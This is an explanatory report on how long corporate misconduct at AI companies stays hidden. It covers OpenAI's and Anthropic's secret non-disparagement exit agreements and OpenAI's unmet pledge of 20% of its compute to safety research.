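# How long misconduct and broken promises at AI companies stay hidden, and what exposes them

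## What a disclosure lag is and how to date one

AI companies have broken promises, kept information from their own directors and bound departing employees to silence, and outsiders have often learned of it only months or years later. The disclosure lag is the time from the start of such conduct to the first public report of it. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Others come from Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

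A first report may rest on unnamed sources, and the company may deny it, so it is useful to measure a confirmation lag as well. This lag runs from the same starting point to the day when documents, sworn testimony or the company's own admission confirm the conduct. The two lags are equal when the first report rests on a leaked document. Otherwise the confirmation lag is longer, sometimes by years.

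Workplace fraud offers a rough yardstick. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from around the world, as described by investigators. The median fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees and 23 months for owners and executives. These figures are only loosely comparable to lags at AI companies, because the employer in these cases is the victim and wants to find the culprit, and because the survey measures time until detection, whether or not the public ever hears of the fraud.

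### The six dates

Both lags depend on dates that people can reasonably dispute. For example, a hypothetical company, Norvane, might promise on its website that outside doctors will review every update to its medical chatbot.

| Date | What fixes it | Norvane |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | The first act, or the first failure to do what the company promised | March 2022: an update goes out without a review |
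| First insiders' knowledge | Staff or directors who took no part in the decision learn of it | June 2022: an engineer notices the missing review |
| First public hint | Someone alludes to the conduct in public without describing it | February 2023: a former employee writes online that standards have slipped |
| First public report | A publication describes the conduct | September 2023: a newspaper reports the skipped reviews, citing two unnamed employees |
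| Confirmation | Documents, sworn testimony or an admission bear the report out | May 2024: a court releases Norvane's emails |
| Remedy | The company stops, reverses or makes good the conduct | August 2024: Norvane brings the reviews back |

Norvane's disclosure lag is 18 months and its confirmation lag is 26. But suppose the emails show that managers settled on the plan in January 2022. Someone who counts from that decision to the emails gets 28 months, while someone who counts from the engineer to the former employee's remark gets 8. They agree on the facts but choose different events to start and end the count.

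The lag starts with the conduct, not the plan, so March is the better start. For a broken promise, it starts when the company breaks the promise rather than when it makes it, because the company may have meant to keep it. If the promise has no deadline, there may be no single day on which the company broke it, and a range is more accurate than a date. A hint does not end the lag, because a reader could not have worked out from it what had happened.

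The choice of end date has also caused trouble in research on accounting fraud. Misconduct at listed companies tends to come out through a series of press reports, corrected accounts, lawsuits and penalties. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff 2017) covers 1,243 cases that ended in penalties from US authorities, with an average of 10.4 such events per case. Researchers commonly rely on four databases, each of which records only one type of event. On average, a case first appears in these databases between 109 and 1,008 days after it became public, depending on the database. Using those dates as the end of the lag would overstate it by roughly three and a half months to almost three years.

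Those researchers had help finding the true first date. An earlier version of the study, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014), reports that the US markets regulator had identified the first revealing event in 72% of cases. No regulator has done this for the AI companies, so their first reports have to come from a search of the press. The lag would shorten if a better search found an earlier report, and it would lengthen if a document not yet public showed an earlier start date.

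The date from which a legal deadline runs can decide a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued in 2024 over its change from a charity to a business. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Musk testified that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2022, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that the main events had been public knowledge since 2019. The jury found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and so had missed a three-year limit for suing, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). A disclosure lag depends on what anyone could have read, so the jury's date, which is based on what one plaintiff knew, cannot simply stand in for the date of a first public report.

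### Concealed or merely unannounced

Companies leave a lot unsaid without hiding it. Emmett Shear ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023. Outsiders learned a year later, when Fortune (2024) went through the nonprofit's tax filing, that the job had paid about $3,700. The delay came from the ordinary timetable for such filings. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, OpenAI had still not published how much money it made as of June 2026. A private American company has no general duty to do so.

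Concealment is active when someone makes a false statement, withholds a document from a person entitled to see it, or uses an instruction or a contract to stop people from talking. Only 11% of the frauds in the ACFE survey involved no concealment, and the most common method of concealment was creating false paper documents. That share probably does not apply to AI companies, because an employee who steals has to hide the theft from an employer who is looking for it, whereas a company that drops a voluntary commitment can often just keep quiet.

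Dropped commitments fall between the two categories. A company doesn't have to lie when it stops doing what it promised. But the promise is still on its website and the company knows people still rely on it, so the longer it stays silent, the harder it is to call that silence innocent.

Allegations in a legal complaint remain allegations however often others repeat them. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) described a large compilation by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press articles and open letters. Much of the material had appeared before. Such a compilation is a convenient index, but each item is only as strong as its original source, and the date that matters is the date of that source.

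Sworn testimony is weaker evidence than contracts, emails or admissions, because two witnesses can swear to opposite accounts. A trial may not settle the matter either. The jurors in Musk's case heard three weeks of testimony and saw the personal journal of Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder. The trial made this evidence public, but according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors decided the case on its timing alone and did not rule on what the evidence proves.

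A disclosure lag also depends on who didn't know. Every employee who signs a contract knows its terms, even if no outsider does, and executives may know things that the directors above them do not. In the ACFE survey, organisations that had discovered a fraud alerted management in 64% of cases, the board of directors in 25% and the media in 1%. When a company has kept something from its own board, the case therefore needs a second lag, which ends when the directors find out. A short delay in informing the board can matter more than a long delay in informing the public, because directors, unlike the public, can dismiss a chief executive the day they find out.

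### OpenAI's board, its shares and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. In March 2019 it announced a profit-making company to raise money and attract staff with "startup-like equity" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a limited return, which for the first investors was at most 100 times their investment. Anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

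OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, which had to put its published charter ahead of anyone's profits. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the mission and investors' interests might conflict. In March 2019, five of the eight directors did not work at OpenAI. Outside directors have great formal power, but they depend on executives to tell them what is going on.

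Most of the cases date from the years of this arrangement, which ended when OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The business is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as returns for shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the corporation, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47% (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

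Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. It also held exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing until the 2025 deal, Fortune (2025) reported. For years, OpenAI relied on Microsoft for much of its money and for its compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that AI companies need to train and run their models.

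Employees depended on OpenAI in a similar way, because it pays them largely in shares. Stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI is not on the stock market, and *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts a listing in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, staff who want cash for their vested equity, meaning equity they have already earned, generally have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which a buyer purchases their shares.

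Such sales have been rare. OpenAI held three between its founding and June 2024: one in mid-2021, one in spring 2023 and one that ran from November 2023 to March 2024. Former employees typically got their turn months after current staff, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2024) republished. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, describes the terms of the next sale, in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share:

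- Sellers must have received their stock more than two years earlier.
- Each could sell at most $10 million worth.
- If too many people wanted to sell, current employees came first, and former employees could count on only $2 million.

These rules were gentler than those of earlier rounds, which had penalised people who left for a competitor. OpenAI loosened the terms in June 2024 after criticism. The sums have kept growing. In 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. A former employee thinking of publicly criticising the company might have most of their wealth in shares that they could sell only when OpenAI arranged a sale.

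### Contracts that keep people quiet and courts that open files

A non-disclosure clause is a promise not to reveal confidential information. It can cover the agreement that contains it, so signers may not even mention that they signed. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover true statements and facts that are already public. OpenAI put both into the exit agreements it asked departing employees to sign. Together they block the most obvious source for a first report, a former employee who knows what happened.

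Lawsuits can get around such promises. In American civil cases, the parties go through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most of this material stays between the parties at first. The public sees what one of them files with the court or shows at trial, and a judge may seal even that so outsiders can't see it. A court can later unseal it, sometimes because a newspaper has asked.

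An email can become public years after someone wrote it, in a lawsuit about something else. The timing depends on the court's calendar, and if the parties settle early, the email may never become public. Researchers can count only the lags that have ended, a limitation known as right truncation.

### Decisions made in the meantime

While conduct stays hidden, people make decisions that depend on it. Engineers choose whether to join a company, and departing employees choose whether to sign the documents it gives them. SoftBank agreed in December 2024 to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at a $157 billion valuation. Partners such as Microsoft commit money and machines for years ahead. Lawmakers weigh whether voluntary safety promises are enough, which is hard to judge without knowing whether companies keep them. Some of these parties learn more in private than the public does, so the public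 lag can overstate how long a large investor went without knowing about the conduct, but it is a better guide to how long a job applicant or legislator went without knowing.

The length of a lag alone is a poor measure of harm. In the ACFE survey, frauds that came to light within six months had a median loss of $40,000, and those that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. Part of that gap comes from losses accumulating, and part probably comes from who was responsible, since executives steal more and go undetected for longer. Broken promises and silenced critics usually don't produce a running total of losses, and the harm depends on what people decided before they found out. A one-month lag just before a vote on an AI law could do more harm than a two-year lag when no such decision is pending.

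## Exit agreements that silenced former employees at OpenAI and Anthropic

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing what they had signed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The public learned of this in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, obtained the paperwork. About six weeks later, it came out that Anthropic had used similar clauses, although it had not threatened anyone's vested equity.

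### How OpenAI's contract worked

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units, which entitled them to a share of its profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules for these units. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Employees at technology companies usually regard vested equity as theirs, much like salary they have already received. But people who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If they didn't, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones, effective the day they left.

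The general release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so new employees' future equity depended on a document that they had not seen and that OpenAI could write later. The agreement protected a few rights, such as the right to sue over things the company did after the employee had left, but not freedom of speech. Few employees who noticed the condition on joining gave it much thought. They had little reason to worry, because a general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far.

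They saw it when they resigned. In the papers that OpenAI (2024) used in the practice's last months, a separation letter repeated the 60-day condition, and the general release that came with it had these main terms:

- **Claims.** The employee gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing.
- **Criticism.** The employee could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This had no end date and no exception for statements that were true.
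- **Secrecy.** The employee had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family could know, but if one of them talked, the employee was liable.
- **Penalties.** If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover damages, its legal fees and the employee's equity.
- **Disputes.** These went to private arbitration in San Francisco, so a quarrel over the contract would probably not have come out in open court either.

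In return, employees kept the units they had already earned and received nothing else.

The release still let former employees file charges with government agencies and give those agencies information, though the employees gave up any money that might result. They could also talk about sexual harassment, and they kept whatever rights American labour law does not let people sign away. They had no similar freedom to speak to reporters.

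The release lapsed after seven days, so employees had less time than the 60 days suggested. Vox reviewed two cases in which former employees had one week to decide. One asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". The other asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

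Most people signed. OpenAI sent a second set of papers to one former employee who had not signed and had sought legal advice, this time threatening to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. The Aestas agreement let the company decide who took part in each sale. It also let the company cancel a former employee's units if it found in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests.

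### Why the contract stayed hidden

Applicants and current staff could see only the harmless-sounding condition about a general release. Only former employees knew what the release contained, and most had promised to keep it confidential, so few could discuss the practice even as more people left and learned of it. Todor Markov, then a researcher at OpenAI, found out about the clause only in 2024, according to Futurism.

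People who had signed understood the secrecy clause to forbid even mentioning that the agreement existed. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) also describes acknowledging the agreement as a violation. Read strictly, the clause covers only the agreement's "terms", so someone might have concluded that mentioning its existence was safe, but with so much money at stake, few people would have wanted to risk it.

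*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the speech limits to 2017 at the latest, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and had no equity it could threaten to take away. One former employee from that period wrote in a comment that when OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism in 2024, they wanted to say so publicly but noticed that the promise not to mention the agreement might still apply. They asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it, but someone less persistent might have stayed silent about the change.

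Such a contract also makes former employees' silence hard to interpret. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in the week of Piper's article. Sutskever left with friendly words. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and explained several days later that he thought the company had moved away from a focus on safety. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether either man was content, cautious or under a legal obligation, and the same had been true of everyone who had left quietly since 2017.

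It is less clear how much criticism the non-disparagement clause prevented. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and went on to lead research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought other pressures mattered more. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already stopped people from revealing what they had seen inside a company. Companies could also make life harder for critics' friends and collaborators without going to court. If she is right, a former employee without a non-disparagement clause would still have had trouble exposing most of the conduct at OpenAI. The non-disparagement clause added a ban on criticism based on public information, and the secrecy clause hid that ban.

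### Kokotajlo refuses and Hilton signs

Former employees who had refused to sign the agreement were best placed to expose it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in the spring of 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would "behave responsibly" as AI approached human-level ability. He did not sign, and according to Piper, he confirmed publicly that this meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum of money. Vested equity at OpenAI was often worth millions of dollars.

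Kokotajlo probably didn't lose his units. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even if they didn't sign. But he couldn't have known this when he refused, because the company's own letter said that people who didn't sign would lose their equity. He was one of the few people willing to accept that loss.

Jacob Hilton, another researcher, signed to keep his vested equity and was bound by the agreement until OpenAI released him in 2024. He then argued, in comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that it was "highly inappropriate" for the company to issue the agreements so widely, but that enforcing one would have looked terrible. He thought an agreement's effect depended mainly on how constrained each person felt. Some may have felt strongly constrained, and others may not even have noticed the clause when they signed. Barnes had noticed it and assumed that OpenAI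 would never sue anyone for a true or reasonable statement. Legal advice later persuaded her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

Hilton and Barnes were both willing to discuss the matter in public, so they are a poor guide to how frightened the average signer was. People who took the threat more seriously would have been less likely to speak. Even an unenforceable clause can keep people silent if they can't afford to challenge it in court.

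### Six days in May 2024

Piper's first article, published on Friday 17 May 2024, described the lifetime ban on criticism, the secrecy clause and the threat to vested equity. OpenAI missed the deadline for comment, then sent a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign an exit agreement. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

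Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged on social media the next day that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and promised to correct it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." By Monday, news outlets were widely reporting the change to the contracts, including Davies (2024) in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*.

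On 22 May Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. It quoted an internal message from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who told staff that the equity provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago." By his account, people inside OpenAI had recognised the problem by about late April, but they had not told the public or, apparently, the former employees still under threat. Kwon told Vox that the company had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. That may be true, but OpenAI corrected it publicly only after a journalist had seen the documents.

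OpenAI replied more fully the same day. It apologised, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and promised to release former employees from it, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. It then wrote to former staff, repeating that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed.

Speech limits and the threat to equity began at different times, so they have different lags.

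| Date | Speech limits | Threat to vested equity |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | 2017 or earlier | 2019 |
| First insiders' knowledge | The first people asked to sign on leaving | The first people asked to sign under the new terms |
| First public hint | Spring 2024: Kokotajlo's public remarks | Spring 2024: Kokotajlo's public remarks |
| First public report | 17 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 |
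| Confirmation | 22 May 2024: leaked documents and OpenAI's statement | 18 May 2024: Altman's post |
| Remedy | From 22 May 2024: OpenAI drops the clause and starts releasing people | From 18 May 2024: Altman promises to correct the papers |

The speech limits went undisclosed for at least six years and four months, and a year longer if they began in early 2017. The equity threat went undisclosed for between about four years and four months and five years and two months, because OpenAI announced its profit-making company only in March 2019. That period would be somewhat shorter if the first departing employee to face the threat left later. Kokotajlo's remarks could arguably count as a first report, but this would change the figures by only a few weeks. Confirmation took another one to five days. Once a reporter had the contract, the company could dispute little except who had known about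 it.

### What Altman knew

Altman's statement that he did not know is hard to reconcile with his signature on the Aestas agreement. The agreement, dated 10 April 2023, contains the clause that cancels the units of anyone who does not sign a release. Altman's name appears three times on the signature page, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice for its members, for whom that company held a power of attorney. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the document without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

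Gizmodo took the leaked papers to suggest that Altman did know, and they support that reading without proving it. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a long legal document, and chief executives do sign such documents on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. The clause mentions only a release of claims, so someone could have read it without knowing that the human resources department was sending out releases with a lifetime ban on criticism. But Altman's apology was about the equity provision, which is in the clause. Either he signed the document without knowing that it allowed people's vested equity to be cancelled, or his statement was false, or he had read the clause and forgotten it.

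Kwon's position is more awkward because he signed the separation letter as general counsel, the company's top lawyer. The letter is much shorter than the Aestas agreement, and one plain sentence in it tells the departing employee that they must sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. It is hard to see what his team had left to "catch" in April 2024. They may have known the wording for years and only then realised how it looked, but that would be different from not knowing. The release itself bears the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

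A year later, in April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov, a former employee who had by then moved to Anthropic, attached a declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements and his part in them. OpenAI did not respond to the accusation directly, and its statement was about the future of its nonprofit.

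Markov worked for a competitor, but he also told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won, which makes it less likely that he was speaking for gain. He could testify to what Altman told the staff, but he could only infer what Altman knew. According to The Decoder, Altman first denied knowing about the agreements, documents with his signature then surfaced, and Markov concluded from "this course of events" that Altman had lied. Vox had already published the same signatures. The judge later refused to accept the brief on the grounds that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her, so nobody tested Markov's declaration in court at that stage.

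OpenAI's other defence, that it never took anyone's equity, has held up better. No former employee has been publicly identified as having lost vested units for refusing to sign. But Piper's articles were about the threat rather than any actual loss of equity, and OpenAI would never have had to carry out the threat if everyone signed. The defence also doesn't address the exclusion from tender offers. Asked about that, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, which leaves open whether people who refused to sign could sell at all.

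### Trying to work out who was still silenced

OpenAI promised to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, but anyone it failed to release would still be unable to say so. At the end of May 2024, aysja and some collaborators compiled a list of former staff and found more than 500 who might have signed one. Only five had publicly reported being released, and seven others had reported that they were never subject to the terms. The list included senior people at the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. This was a serious worry because someone who has secretly promised not to disparage a company is badly placed to assess its products.

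The post proposed a remedy modeled on the warrant canary, a statement some telecommunications firms used to publish on their websites saying they had never received a secret government order for customer data. If such an order arrived, a firm could delete the statement, and alert readers would infer what had happened. For OpenAI, the post proposed that everyone who was free to speak say so, which would make the silence of the rest a sign that they might not be.

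A former employee's silence is good evidence that they are still under the agreement only if most released people announce their release, and there were many reasons not to. Hilton thought that some were still deciding what to say, some did not want to be associated with a controversy, and some had never wanted to criticise OpenAI. A few may have been unsure whether they could mention the agreement at all, like the former employee who wrote to ask. Suppose that one released person in twenty would announce it, and that nobody still under the agreement would. An observer who starts at even odds on a particular person and then hears nothing should raise the chance that they are still under it only from 50% to about 51%.

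The list also included some people by mistake. Its compilers corrected the post after three people it had singled out as working in AI policy or evaluation said they had never signed. One former employee had left before any equity vested and was never bound by a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI seems not to have applied the practice to everyone, at least in its early years.

Former employees' own accounts were better evidence. Piper replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was confident OpenAI had widely withdrawn the agreements. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her they had received it, as did many others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email, except people with mutual agreements, who included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who now led Anthropic.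 People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but those she knew of could get a release by asking.

Most of the 500 were probably free of their agreements by the summer of 2024, if they had ever signed them. Piper's contacts had no obvious feature in common that would have led OpenAI to release them and not the others, and secretly keeping some agreements in force would have been risky for a company that had just apologised for them. But people who talk to journalists are not a random sample, and aysja still worried that OpenAI might not have released a few important people.

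Barnes pointed out that OpenAI's emails might not have changed the release, which could be amended only in a document signed by both parties. The wording also differed from person to person. In some emails, OpenAI stated that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, while in others it lifted only the bans on criticism and on soliciting the company's staff and business partners. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific allegations thin, and noted the letter's explanation that employees' agreements kept them from saying more.

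### Anthropic's severance agreements

Around the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He added that he was not aware of Anthropic withholding vested equity. He could not publish his evidence without exposing his sources.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered within days, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on 4 July that the answer was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had concluded that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since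 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish had expressed regret that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka immediately disputed this, replying that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. A researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. He thought McCandlish might not have known, and Anthropic released him from the whole agreement. After being pressed, McCandlish wrote that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement.

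Anthropic's version was considerably milder. Someone who refused to sign would typically have lost severance, the weeks or months of extra pay that a company offers to some departing employees, usually those it dismisses or lays off. At OpenAI, they risked losing equity that had vested over years. The clauses were also common. One start-up founder reported finding both the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause in two severance templates, one from a leading investor and one from a law firm. It is not known how many people signed at Anthropic, but at least one employee who left in mid-2023 says he never received such an agreement.

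Still, Anthropic's clauses stayed hidden from the public, much as OpenAI's had. They became public about two years after the one agreement with a known date. The delay could be as long as three years if Anthropic used the clauses from its founding in 2021. When the OpenAI story broke, Piper said that other leading AI companies did not have similar policies. She was right about vested equity, but she does not seem to have come across Anthropic's clauses, even after weeks of reporting on this kind of contract.

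Anthropic began to change its agreements two weeks after Vox's first article but did not announce it until Habryka's post, a month later. Critics have held this against the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises one critique, that Anthropic backed off only after the public criticism of OpenAI. The dates fit that view, but Anthropic may also have learned from a competitor's mistake and been slow to say so. McCandlish's assurance was limited to safety concerns. When a former employee asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the old clauses against other kinds of criticism, the company's public replies did not clearly answer.

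## OpenAI's unmet pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety research

OpenAI's best-known safety pledge was public, unlike its secret exit agreements, but outsiders could not see whether the company was keeping it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the problem of controlling AI smarter than people, and set up the Superalignment team to lead the work. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and six people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

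### Two versions of the promise

OpenAI states the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment*, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote and OpenAI published on 5 July 2023. In the opening summary, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises the same share of the same compute, spread over four years, for work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent.

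The two versions differ on who gets the compute. In the summary, "this effort" most naturally means the new team. In the longer version, the team is only OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and the company expects "many teams to contribute". Neither version includes a schedule. It is unclear whether "secured" covered only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those Microsoft had agreed to supply later.

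The words "to date" limit the pledge to what OpenAI had in July 2023, but many people missed this. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything it would have until 2027. OpenAI did little to correct the impression. On its safety page, it wrote of "committing 20% of our compute", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published policies. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

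### How much compute the pledge could mean

The team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said there were never any clear metrics. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year until the fourth, when most of the compute would arrive.

A made-up example shows how much these differ. Suppose OpenAI's July 2023 chips provide 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total then doubles annually.

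| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the July 2023 stock for three years, then the bulk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |
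| *OpenAI's total* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | *1,500* | *100%* |

As OpenAI's computing power grows, a fixed share of its July 2023 stock becomes a smaller share of the total. At 20 units a year, the safety work would get a fifth of OpenAI's compute at first and only 2.5% in the fourth year. The pledge as most people understood it, a fifth of everything, would provide fifteen times as much compute as the smallest interpretations.

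The 5% reading is also generous to OpenAI, because four years at 5% add up to 20% only if the July 2023 stock counts as a single year's worth of computing. The same chips would run for all four years. If they provide 100 units of computing a year, they would provide 400 in total, and a fifth of that is 80. If OpenAI gave safety research 2 units a year for the first three years, it would have to give 74 in the fourth to reach 80, or about three quarters of its original chips.

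Missing the pledge was hard to prove because OpenAI had not published which reading it meant. A company that wanted outsiders to hold it to the promise would have done so. After ten months, the team should have received about 17 units if it was due 20% of the July 2023 stock each year, and about 4 if it was due 5%. If OpenAI was saving most of the computing power for last, the team could have received fewer than 2 units and still been on schedule.

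### Refused requests for chips

OpenAI divides its compute among teams in a budget reassessed every quarter. According to Kahn's six sources, the Superalignment team got far less than the pledged amount in these regular allocations. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. OpenAI's leaders also routinely rejected these requests from the Superalignment team, even though the team's total compute never came near 20%.

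Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

A company that budgets by quarter can miss a four-year pledge without anyone deciding to abandon it, because each quarter some product seems more urgent and there seems to be time to catch up later. The refusals of flex requests are harder to excuse this way, since managers who meant to make up the shortfall could easily have started by granting them.

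The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising superintelligence. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team's size might explain a slow start, since OpenAI could perhaps have argued that so few people, about 25 by the end, could not have made good use of a fifth of the company's chips. It does not explain why OpenAI refused the team chips it had asked for.

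Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

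Both accounts could be true, because access can be poor from the start and then get worse. But if the refusals started only after the failed firing, OpenAI may have meant its July pledge and changed its priorities once the team's champion had lost his standing. If they started right away, the company had promised a share of its computing power that it was not prepared to provide.

### Leike's posts and the end of the team

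Leike announced his resignation on Wednesday 15 May 2024, a day after Sutskever, and explained it that Friday in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and that they had "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He thought much more of the company's effort should have gone into security, monitoring, alignment and preparing for the next generations of models, but wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

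He said little about compute. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He did not mention the 20% pledge or say who had turned down the team's requests. Readers who remembered the pledge could have guessed that something had gone wrong with it, but they could not have told how serious the problem was.

TechCrunch, citing someone on the team, reported that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running log of the departures, lists that report under the same Friday. Kahn's article followed on Tuesday 21 May and was more damaging, because it had six sources and tied the refusals directly to the pledge. The six sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

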